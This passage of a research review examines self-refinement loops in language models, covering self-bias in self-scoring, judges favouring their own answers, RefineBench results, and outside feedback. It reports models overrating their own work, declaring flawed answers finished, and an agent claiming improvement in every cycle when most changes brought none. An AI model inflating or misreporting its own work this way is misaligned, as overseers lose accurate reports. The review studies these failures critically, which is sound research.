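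Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. They also left out two judges that barely distinguished between selections. For each quality, at least 81% of these two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. After these changes, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

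In the second part, each selection was labelled as the judge's own or as another language model's, and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, while the true source made no significant difference. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for text labelled as their own and lowered them for text labelled as another model's.

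In a smaller test with research proposals, the own-work label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered scores for feasibility.

Chae and colleagues mention that such labels could distort scores in self-refinement. But in Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, the critic's prompt called the draft a machine translation and gave no author, so a label can't explain that gap. Labels could matter more in loops that keep the whole conversation in the prompt, as Self-Refine does. But a label that stays the same in every round should raise all the scores by a similar amount, which would add to the self-bias without making it grow.

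The blind result shows that these judges don't favour their own choices as such, but it doesn't show that they would score their own translations without bias. With the prose removed, the story selections contained none of the judge's own wording and no factual errors. The experiment therefore couldn't test two of the three proposed causes of self-bias, the judge's familiarity with its own wording and its failure to detect its own errors.

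### The comparison a refinement study needs

These newer experiments all score each text in a single pass, so they don't measure whether self-bias grows during refinement. A judge could treat its own first answers fairly but become too generous after five revisions, and a strong but constant preference for its own text would not be amplification. This limit applies both to Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most apparent self-preference in mathematics is ordinary misjudgement and to Pombal and colleagues' evidence that some favouritism is real.

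To study the growth, the same judge has to score equally good drafts by other models in every round. Several models run their loops on the same items. In each round, the judge scores its own drafts and the other models' drafts with the same prompt and without names. The researchers then match drafts by outside score. If $B_t^{\text{own}}$ is the judge's Bias on its own drafts in round $t$, and $B_t^{\text{other}}$ is its Bias on the matched drafts, then its favouritism and the growth of that favouritism are

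$$F_t = B_t^{\text{own}} - B_t^{\text{other}} \qquad \text{Growth} = F_T - F_0$$

Suppose that the judge's Bias on its own translations rises from 8 points to 14. Here are two invented results for the matched drafts:

| Bias on other models' drafts, round 0 | Round 10 | Favouritism, round 0 | Round 10 | Growth in favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The first row would mean that the judge overrates revised text whoever wrote it, so favouritism would not explain the amplification. In the second row, five of the six points of growth are specific to the judge's own drafts. Recognition, familiarity or a blind spot specific to that model could still explain those five points. Pairing the judge's drafts with others' drafts that contain the same mistake, such as the same wrong final answer in mathematics, would make a blind spot less likely.

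Models need to be compared after round 0 as well, using drafts from the same round. Revision may make every model's drafts smoother, so a judge that rewards smooth text would seem to favour itself if its own tenth revisions were compared with other models' first drafts.

The loops should also accept every revision. The keep-if-higher rule would select the judge's own drafts using the judge's scores and the other drafts using other models' scores. The judge would then tend to score its own drafts higher because of how they were selected, which would look like favouritism.

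Matching drafts by BLEURT score can also hide favouritism, because BLEURT is noisy. If the other models are better translators than the judge, some of their drafts will match the judge's only because BLEURT scored them too low. The judge may then rightly score those drafts higher than its own, which would offset any bias towards its own text. Human ratings of a sample of the matched pairs would show how large this problem is.

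Researchers can also test familiarity directly when they use open models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records the likelihood each judge assigns to each response and measures how controlling for that likelihood changes the estimated preference for the judge's own model family. A refinement study could do the same for every draft in every round.

These tests would require few new texts, because Xu and colleagues already had six models translate the same 100 sentences per language over ten rounds. Having one judge score two other models' drafts at rounds 0, 5 and 10 would take 600 more critiques per language, not counting any repeated scoring.

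## Whether larger and newer models inflate less

Comparing judges and authors properly would take new experiments. Running the loop with a larger or newer model would be simpler. Xu and colleagues list model size as one of two ways to reduce self-bias, along with external feedback, but their evidence on size comes from a single experiment.

### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Xu and colleagues ran the Yoruba translation loop with the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. All three models overrated their translations. The Bias of the 70B model levelled off after round 5, while that of the two smaller models kept growing. Xu and colleagues report this result only as curves, without averages or confidence intervals.

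Models from one family share a design and training method, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on essays. But results from one family and one language pair can't show that size helps in general. The 70B model is also probably the better translator, and better translations leave less room for overrating. If the 7B model's translations deserve −22 and the 70B model's deserve −14, and both critics end up giving full marks of 0, Bias ends at 22 for the small model and 14 for the large one. The large model's curve would be lower and would flatten once its self-scores reached 0, even if its critic were no better. Xu and colleagues don't report the self-scores that would rule out this ceiling problem, which arises here again. Having all three models score the same translations would separate skill at judging from skill at translating.

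Across model families, size is a poor predictor of self-bias. With a single translation per sentence, LLaMA-2 7B had a lower Bias than Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, which both have more total parameters. GPT-4 at first overrated its word coverage more than GPT-3.5 did.

### Thirty-four models revising without help

*RefineBench*, published in November 2025, tested far more models, including some from the summer of 2025. It has 1,000 problems in 11 subjects. About half are in mathematics or statistics, and the rest include California bar exam questions and essay questions from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers edited it. Experts with doctorates reviewed the checklists for 100 problems and considered 96% of the items appropriate.

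GPT-4.1 marked the answers and agreed with human judgements 90% of the time. An answer passes only if it meets every item. After the first answer, each model had up to four chances to revise it, so the five turns correspond to rounds 0 to 4. In one condition the models received no feedback, and in another they received the checklist items that their last answer had failed. These are the pass rates for seven of the models:

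| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, failed items supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Without feedback, 20 of the 34 models passed fewer problems at the end than at the start, and 14 passed more. The changes ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, or a net 18 problems. If 40 answers had gone from fail to pass and 22 from pass to fail, the 95% interval for the net gain would run from about 3 to 33 problems, so a gain of this size in one model is weak evidence of improvement.

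The pattern across models is more convincing. Nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models improved, compared with five of the other 23 models. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) Similarly, of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B from the same release, the one with reasoning gained 1.4 points and the one without lost 1.6, though the one without still finished ahead, at 19.3% against 17.4%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer raised its scores but didn't make its revisions much more useful.

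The pass rates of the three LLaMA models show no benefit from size, but one of them started at 1.4% and had little room to fall. The share of individual checklist items met is more informative. After four revisions, that share had fallen by 36% for the 8B model, 17% for the 70B model and 8% for the 405B model, each relative to its starting value. Revising therefore did less damage to the larger models' output, but none of the models improved.

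*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a refinement loop with smaller reasoning models. When GPT-4.1 judged the answers, extra rounds helped a model with 14 billion parameters, but models with 7 billion or fewer did not improve or got worse. On factual questions, however, very small models sometimes gained a little from extra rounds, so the effect of size also depends on the task.

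Counting an answer as a pass only if it meets every item can also hide damage from revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed more problems after revising, but the average share of items it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. Its revisions made some answers meet every item but made others worse.

### Fixing known faults and finding unknown ones

The models improved much more when they were given the checklist items they had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 81.7% of the problems after one revision and 98.4% by the fifth turn. Small models benefited much less. LLaMA-3.1 8B reached 30.1%, and a 1B LLaMA model only 1.8%. *FinLFQA* found a similar limit in long answers to financial questions, where criticism from a 70B model helped a 3B model but not a 1B one. A model seems to need a certain size to act on criticism, but more parameters don't always help, since LLaMA-3.1 70B finished ahead of the 405B version.

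These pass rates overstate the models' ability to correct themselves, because some checklist items contain the answer. In one RefineBench biology problem, the model must identify which three of eight descriptions of mimicry and camouflage are entirely correct. One checklist item includes the numbers of those three, so a model that receives it as feedback can copy them.

In another test, the researchers gave two models the full checklist without telling them which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the fifth turn. LLaMA-3.1 70B's rose from 4.7% to 45.0% and then 48.2%. Both models gained about 70% as much as they did when given the failed items. The researchers concluded that the models can revise their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. When given only half of the failed items, the models corrected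 those but still struggled with the rest.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the missing checklist matters too. Without it, a model has to guess what the checklist requires, so its answer can fail even if the model judged it fairly by a sensible standard. In the translation experiments, the critic's prompt at least described the types and severity of errors. Even with the full checklist, about a quarter of Gemini's final answers failed at least one item. Gemini may have overlooked those faults or been unable to correct them.

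### Stopping with incomplete answers

RefineBench prompted the models to stop if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". Most stopped around the third or fourth turn on average, but no model passed more than 31.3% of the problems by the end. Many must therefore have declared answers finished when those answers still failed the checklist.

Declaring an answer finished is similar to giving it full marks, but RefineBench didn't have the models score their drafts. It measures the quality of the answers and when models stop refining them, so it shows that improvement stalls but not that self-bias grows.

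The stopping decisions are not a substitute for self-scores, because a model that has stopped doesn't start again. The number of incomplete answers declared finished can therefore rise but never fall, even if the critic never becomes more lenient. The same is true of the number of perfect scores under the keep-if-higher rule.

RefineBench found that, across 32 models, those that stopped refining later tended to pass fewer problems (−0.48, probably the correlation coefficient). Stronger models may stop earlier because they have less left to fix, so early stopping isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgement.

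The results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 suggest another possible cause of growing self-bias. After the first turn, its reasoning became 70% shorter, and expressions associated with checking, such as "wait" and "alternatively", became much rarer. Between the second and third turns, the share of checklist items it met fell from 44.3% to 33.7%. If a model checks its work less carefully in later rounds, it will find fewer errors and score itself higher even if the text stays the same. The results can't confirm this, because the researchers collected no self-scores and relied on counting keywords, which they acknowledge is imprecise.

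### Stronger judges and self-preference

Several studies have reported that larger models favour their own answers more when they act as judges. Part of this preference is justified, because larger models give the better answer more often.

A preference remained when Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline of other models' wrong answers, and it grew with size among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MMLU. The last column multiplies the number of wrong answers by the excess:

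| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers (points) | Excess votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 | 10 |

The larger judges favoured their own wrong answers more strongly, but they gave fewer wrong answers. If all five judges faced the same questions, the number of excess votes barely changed from 7B upwards, and total votes for the judge's own wrong answers fell from about 93 to 31.

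The uncorrected figures can even show the opposite trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5 judges voted for their own worse answers 49.8% of the time at 0.5B and 22.3% at 32B, but the excess over their rate for other models' worse answers rose from about zero to 11.9 points.

A newer model of the same size can also show more self-preference. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points, about three times the 7.3 points of its predecessor, Llama 3.1 70B.

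These single votes show why a lower average Bias can be misleading, though they don't measure growth over rounds. On a pass/fail task, a weak model might get 60% of its drafts wrong and approve half of the wrong ones, while a strong model gets 10% wrong and approves 90% of those. If neither rejects a correct draft, Bias is 0.30 for the weak model and 0.09 for the strong one, yet the strong model is far worse at detecting its own errors. On a harder task, where the strong model made more errors, its Bias could exceed the weak model's.

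### Evidence from 2026 models

A brief search of preprints found no study repeating Xu and colleagues' ten-round measurement on models from 2025 or 2026, but it could easily have missed one. The March 2026 survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* still cites only their 2024 study on the amplification of self-preference.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports the closest newer experiment. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each wrote projects consisting of code and a short paper. A model graded each project against a 26-item rubric, and the writer revised it twice using the grades, the comments and a report on whether the code ran. The experiment paired every writer with every grader, including itself.

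On average, the models scored their own final submissions about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did. General leniency can't easily explain this gap, because each model graded both its own work and everyone else's, so a lenient grader raises both sides of the comparison. Random variation is also unlikely to explain it. When the same grader scored a submission more than once, the scores differed by almost 4 points on average, but such differences largely cancel over many submissions.

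The 9 points may not come entirely from favouritism, though. When a model graded its own work throughout the loop, the revisions followed its own comments, so the final version probably suited its reading of the rubric better than the other graders' readings. The comparison also can't detect errors that all seven graders overlook, so the models may overrate their work by more than 9 points. And because the figure describes only final submissions, it isn't evidence that the gap grew over the rounds.

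Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested a newer model over more rounds but did not have it score its own output. GPT-5.5 revised each of 50 machine learning abstracts ten times, under instructions to improve the writing and preserve the content. The loop had no separate criticism step and kept every revision. At a temperature of 0, an abstract first came back unchanged after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, small changes continued for longer.

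Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten of the abstracts, and rated the tenth revision best every time. It gave the final versions full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Gemini may favor the same style of prose as GPT-5.5. The task also mainly tests writing style, which had improved in the older translation loops too.

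Because the text converges quickly, a test for growing self-bias would be easy to run. GPT-5.5 could score every version, including the later ones that no longer differ. Any rise in its scores after the text stopped changing could not be due to the revisions.

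## Giving the model feedback from outside

After larger models, the other remedy that Xu and colleagues propose for self-bias is external feedback, in which a person, a tool or another model criticises the draft. This can improve the draft, and it can also replace an inflated score with an accurate one. Both effects lower the measured Bias, because

$$\text{change in Bias} = \text{change in the average score} - \text{change in average quality}$$

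After ten rounds of self-refinement from Yoruba, GPT-4 scored its translations at about −0.5 and the human rater gave them about −15. If outside feedback raised their quality to −5 and GPT-4 still gave them −0.5, Bias would fall from 14.6 to 4.5, although GPT-4 would be no better at judging. If an accurate outside scorer took over the scoring instead, Bias would fall to zero, but the translations would be as bad as before. We therefore can't tell from a lower Bias alone whether the translations or the scoring improved.

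### Error locations from a reference translation

Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a model that finds errors in a translation by comparing it with a reference text. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, in the same format as the self-feedback, but no corrections. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini used it to revise their Yoruba translations for five rounds. BLEURT scores improved for all three models, and Bias was lower than with self-feedback. The paper shows the results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

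The sentence about the diabetic mice, which self-refinement never repaired, came out much better:

| Round | GPT-4's translation of the spoken words | Human score | InstructScore's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −10 |
| 1 | "At this point, we have four mice without diabetes that were diabetic" | −2 | −6 |
| 2 | "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic" | −1 | −1 |

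The human score of −2 for the middle version amounts to two minor errors. That seems generous, because the sentence still has four mice instead of four-month-old mice. InstructScore's −6 may therefore be more accurate.

The last version also matches the reference almost word for word, including the awkward phrase "that are non-diabetic that". GPT-4 may have recalled the sentence from its training data, since the test set is public. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check whether the feedback contains any of the reference's wording.

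This is oracle feedback, because InstructScore uses a reference translation. Someone who needs a new Yoruba sentence translated doesn't have one. Without it, a critic would have to understand the Yoruba, and GPT-4 failed to do that. The experiment suggests that GPT-4 can repair some errors once they are pointed out, but not that those errors are easy to locate in practice.

The lower Bias is also no evidence that feedback made GPT-4's own judgement less inflated, because it compares InstructScore's scores with BLEURT's and doesn't show how GPT-4 would have scored the improved drafts. InstructScore and BLEURT both work from the same reference, so they were likely to agree better than GPT-4 and BLEURT did. Xu and colleagues note that InstructScore could be too harsh on poor drafts and that its scores came closer to BLEURT's as the drafts improved.

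Part of the improvement in quality may also come from selection rather than from the feedback. If the keep-if-higher rule used InstructScore's scores, the loop was choosing among drafts using scores that depend on the reference. Suppose that six drafts vary in quality with a standard deviation of 3 points and that the scorer's noise is 1 point. The selection model described earlier then gives an average gain of 3.6 points, even if the reviser ignores the criticism. If the noise is 4 points, the gain is 2.3 points. To separate the two effects, one could run the loop with InstructScore choosing the drafts and GPT-4 writing the criticism, and then with the roles reversed.

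### What each kind of feedback costs

The options differ in how much they tell the model and in what it takes to produce them:

| Feedback | What the model learns | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail signal | Whether the draft is wrong | A known answer or a test | The model repeats the same mistake or makes a new one |
| Error locations | Where to look, and how serious each error is | A reference text or an expert reader | The model doesn't know what to write instead |
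| Full critique | What went wrong and how to approach a repair | An expert, or a critic that can see the solution | The model doesn't carry out the advice, or the critique gives the answer away |
| Tool output | Exact facts about whatever the tool checks | Writing and running the check | Faults that the tool doesn't check remain |
| Another model's critique | Whatever that model notices | At least one more model call per round | The critic misses the same errors |
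| User's comment | What one reader found wrong | The user's time, after a bad answer | The comment is vague, mistaken or a matter of taste |

The order is approximate. A tool, a second model or a user can supply anything from a bare "wrong" to a complete correction.

Human feedback quickly becomes time-consuming because a loop needs it in every round. At the pace of the student who rated the Yoruba translations, marking the errors in 100 translations over five rounds would take ten hours. Model critics require less human work, but if they are reliable only when given the correct answer, most of the work is in obtaining that answer.

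### Critiques written with the answer in view

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how much models gain when the feedback is about as good as it can be. Five models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, answered questions from nine sets, including competition maths, graduate-level science and long multiplication. After a wrong answer the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt. The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

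- a statement that the answer was wrong
- a critique by the same model, written with the correct answer in view
- a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, also written with the correct answer in view

The critics also saw the worked solution when there was one. A filter removed the final answer from their critiques but left intermediate steps in.

Better feedback raised scores substantially. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Maverick finished at 73.3% on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, and 96.5% on GPQA, the science questions. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with the bare statement. Llama 3.3 70B's scores were 26.7 and 6.6 points higher.

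Comparing kinds of feedback with each other is fairer than comparing the final answers with the first ones. The loop stops as soon as an answer is right, so accuracy can only rise, even if the feedback doesn't help. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would solve it within ten attempts 89% of the time.

But the models didn't make full use of even the bare statement that their answer was wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Given only that statement, Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong at the end. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options after being told that these were wrong.

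The researchers estimated the accuracy that each model would reach if it used all the valid feedback. Even with full critiques, the best models stayed 15 to 25% below this ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, had failed to solve. On four of the question sets, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the failures to Claude not using sound feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

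The percentages are based on small counts. One split on GPQA is 85.7% to 14.3%, which fits six questions against one. The researchers also use "resistance" for failures that may have different causes. A model may ignore a critique, or it may follow the critique and still be unable to do the calculation. On multiplication with the rules of base 16, no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds, and inability seems the more likely explanation.

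The researchers found no good explanation in the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Raising the randomness of the answers from round to round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy stayed below the ceiling.

These results suggest that biased self-evaluation only partly explains why refinement fails. The models didn't have to evaluate anything, because the loop used the correct answers to decide when to stop, yet some errors survived. Even with an accurate judge, a model's limited ability to revise can leave errors in place. Faulty revisions after sound criticism were rare in Madaan and colleagues' sample, but they are bound to make up a larger share of the failures once nearly all the criticism is sound.

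### Exact feedback from a program

A critique can be wrong even if its author has seen the answer. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using only requirements that a program can check. In one group of tasks, the text had to have an exact number of words and keep certain phrases. In the others, it had to contain given words in given places, or combine a number of sentences with limits on their length or vocabulary. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, with details such as how many words to add. Nineteen models each had eight revisions per case, with 480 cases in each group.

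The program's verdict is also the outside score, so there is no scoring error at all. Success still ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%, averaged over the three groups:

| Model | Exact length | Words in given places | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
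| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

For the strongest recent models, exact feedback was nearly enough on these tasks. But the figures include first drafts that already met the requirements, so they don't measure revision alone.

In the main experiment each model revised its own draft, so models that wrote better first drafts had less to fix. The researchers therefore gave the same drafts to different models in 240 of the exact-length cases. When revising GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 itself 8.3%. Across six such comparisons, Llama led three models of similar or somewhat larger size by 42 to 77 percentage points. The ability to act on feedback is therefore largely separate from the ability to write a good first draft, at least for word counts.

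Another test used the same text but varied the requested change in length. A 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged, whether the feedback was to remove 10 words or add 20. Larger models in the same family didn't consistently come closer to the requested change.

In the three groups, 79 to 90% of the failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. The researchers took runs that had begun to repeat and removed everything but the current draft and feedback from the prompt. For exact-length tasks, this raised the chance of a new draft in the next round by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points. On the other tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition worse. Removing the history is easy to try when a loop stalls, but few of the stalled drafts will recover.

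Checks of this kind also have narrow coverage. In *FinLFQA*, a test with questions about pairs of companies' quarterly reports, the models had to supply code for their calculations, and the refinement loop ran it and showed them the result. The share of code that ran rose from 20.1% to 27.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 26.3% to 29.8% for GPT-4o, but their overall answer scores changed by only 0.1 and 0.2 points on a scale from 3 to 15. Code that runs can still calculate the wrong thing, so judging the loop only by the share of code that ran would overstate its progress.

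### Critiques from another model

*FinLFQA* also compared a model's own criticism with another model's. GPT-4o scored the answers for accuracy, correct numbers and supporting evidence:

| Model revising | No refinement | Own criticism | Another model's criticism | Other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | Llama 3.3 70B |
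| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | Fino1-8B |

The paper's two results tables give different figures for the 1B model. The first two figures here come from the main table, because those in the other table appear to have been copied from the wrong rows. By these figures, the 70B model's criticism undid most of the damage from self-criticism but left the 1B model's answers no better than its first drafts. The 3B model's final answers scored half a point higher than its first drafts.

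The evidence that self-criticism does harm is clear only for these small models. The main table also covers six larger models, whose scores changed by at most 0.2 points.

Fino1-8B is the same size as the model it criticised, but its developers had trained it further on finance. The overall score rose only slightly, while the measure of correct numbers rose from 27.0 to 30.9. This suggests that further training on the subject can make a critic helpful without making it larger. However, the comparison didn't include an ordinary 8B model from another family, which might have helped just as much.

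A second model adds little if it misses the same errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models pick the better of two revisions, only one of which had fixed a known error. When Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, it chose the fixed one 54.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model from the same family, did so 54.6% of the time. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B had written both versions, Qwen chose correctly in 67.6% of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.8%.

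In another test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's pairs. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed unaided, and 72.2% for errors it had fixed only with help. Some errors may be hard for every model, so this doesn't prove a blind spot particular to Gemini. The cause matters little when choosing a second critic, because an error that both models miss stays in the text.

### Comments from users

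The same study measured how much a user's comment improves a revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant one error in each. It might reverse a cause and its effect, delete an essential step, swap a name or number, or invert a condition. With four kinds of error, this gave 2,000 faulty answers. The same model wrote short comments in the style of an impatient user. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without a comment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the error was gone:

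| Comment | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "That's wrong" or similar | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 answers per model. The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen, 42.7% without a comment and 77.9% with the correction, but the gain is similar. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check.

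Each step up in information helped both models, and the weaker one gained more. Qwen still failed to fix about one error in five when the comment included the correction. The bare "wrong" did not always help. In the subsample, Gemini's success rate on reversed causes and effects fell from 84.8% to 79.6% with this feedback, though the drop may be due to chance.

These figures also overstate how well unaided revision works, because the researchers knew that every answer contained an error and told the model to improve it. In ordinary use, somebody first has to notice that the answer is wrong.

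The researchers repeated the comparison with comments from 1,000 real conversations. Success rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This evidence is weaker, partly because human agreement with the automatic check was poor (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The check also scored whether the revision addressed the user's comment, which favours a model that has read the comment. Many real comments reflect one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. A model used to sort the critical comments classified only 48% of them as relevant to other people with the same question.

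The comments clearly improved the drafts, but a model judging the results often preferred revisions made without them. Across all 2,000 planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision made without the comment in 37.8% of pairs and the one made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Preferring the revision made without the comment isn't necessarily a mistake when both versions fixed the error, but in the 205 pairs where only the version with the comment had fixed it, the judge still preferred the faulty version 39% of the time. For Gemini's revisions in the real conversations, it preferred the version that had not addressed the comment in 63% of such pairs.

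Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge gives higher scores to polished writing. The models made more changes to tone and layout without a comment, and more changes to the content with one.

These were choices between two texts, not scores for one draft, and nobody measured self-bias over rounds. But they show that good feedback doesn't automatically produce good scores. If the model also chooses which version to keep based on its own preference, it can receive a correct repair from a user and then discard it. Catching that would require an outside check on which version is accepted.

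## Deciding which revision to keep and when to stop

A self-refinement loop needs a source of criticism and a rule for accepting revisions, and the two can come from different places. An expert can write the criticism while the model decides which draft to keep, or the model can criticise its own draft while a program decides. Someone also has to choose how many rounds to run.

### Three ways to accept a change

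Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three ways of accepting changes. An AI agent edited a website's signup pages to get more visitors to register. In each of six cycles it proposed a change, and an evaluator either kept or discarded it. The evaluator was one of the following:

- the agent's own report on whether the change was an improvement
- a stronger model that read the files, the latest change and its own past verdicts
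- a count of signups by simulated users

The simulator calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps the process took and how long the text was. The site started at 33.3 signups on average, and each evaluator had three runs:

| Evaluator | Changes accepted (of 6) | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest signups | Final signups |
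|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes brought none. Relying on its reports therefore meant keeping every change. In one run, signups rose from 33 to 104 over the first three changes, then fell to 91 over the next three.

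The stronger model was a better filter, but four of the nine changes it accepted (44%) were regressions, meaning that they lowered signups. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements (37.5%). Both percentages are rough because the counts are so small. The 0% for measured signups is true by definition, because that evaluator accepted only changes that raised the count.

Park and Choi argue that the model judge lacked information rather than skill. The judge had the page's length, but not how many signups the extra length would lose. They tested this with a second task, where the page had to meet five visible requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge then made no errors, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report still achieved nothing. The second task was also easier, so the comparison doesn't fully separate missing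 information from difficulty.

The measured evaluator normally gave the agent the number of signups each change had produced. In three further runs it returned only its verdict, and the final average was 110.0 instead of 113.0. Most of the benefit seems to come from accepting the right changes rather than from more detailed feedback. But single runs ended between 92 and 130, so three runs per version could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference.

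The study is a pilot with one agent model and simulated users, and its error rates depend on how the researchers weighted the four features. The simulator also rewarded some doubtful changes. When the agent removed an email verification step, the count rose by seven, but the model judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified signups, a reason many site owners would accept.

### Noise in the outside score

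The simulator had no noise, but real outside scores do, so keeping whichever version scores higher selects for luck, as it does with self-scores. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured this in loops where agents revised their own prompts and tools. When the loop accepted any version with a higher score on a reused set of test items, 45.59% of the accepted versions were worse than the ones they replaced. A statistical test that required stronger evidence before each replacement reduced the share to 2.78%.

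In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) count how many items a change fixes and how many it breaks. Five fixed and three broken is weak evidence of improvement, because a change with no real effect would do at least that well 36% of the time. For eight fixed and none broken, the figure is 0.4%.

Both tests suit a change that applies to many items, such as a new instruction. A single translation is only one item, so nobody can test whether its third draft is really better than its second. One can, however, test a general rule, such as "always return the second revision", by applying it to many items.

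### A gain that depended on knowing the answer

Such a rule has to work without the correct answer. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) show how much this matters in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*. They had a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL draw a box around an object in an image from a description such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". The model then saw its box drawn on the image and corrected it twice. A box counted as right if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

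The researchers trained one version of the model on worked corrections, and trained a second version further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate final boxes. They tested several ways of choosing among the three boxes on 505 images:

| Box returned | Trained on corrections | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| First one after which the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
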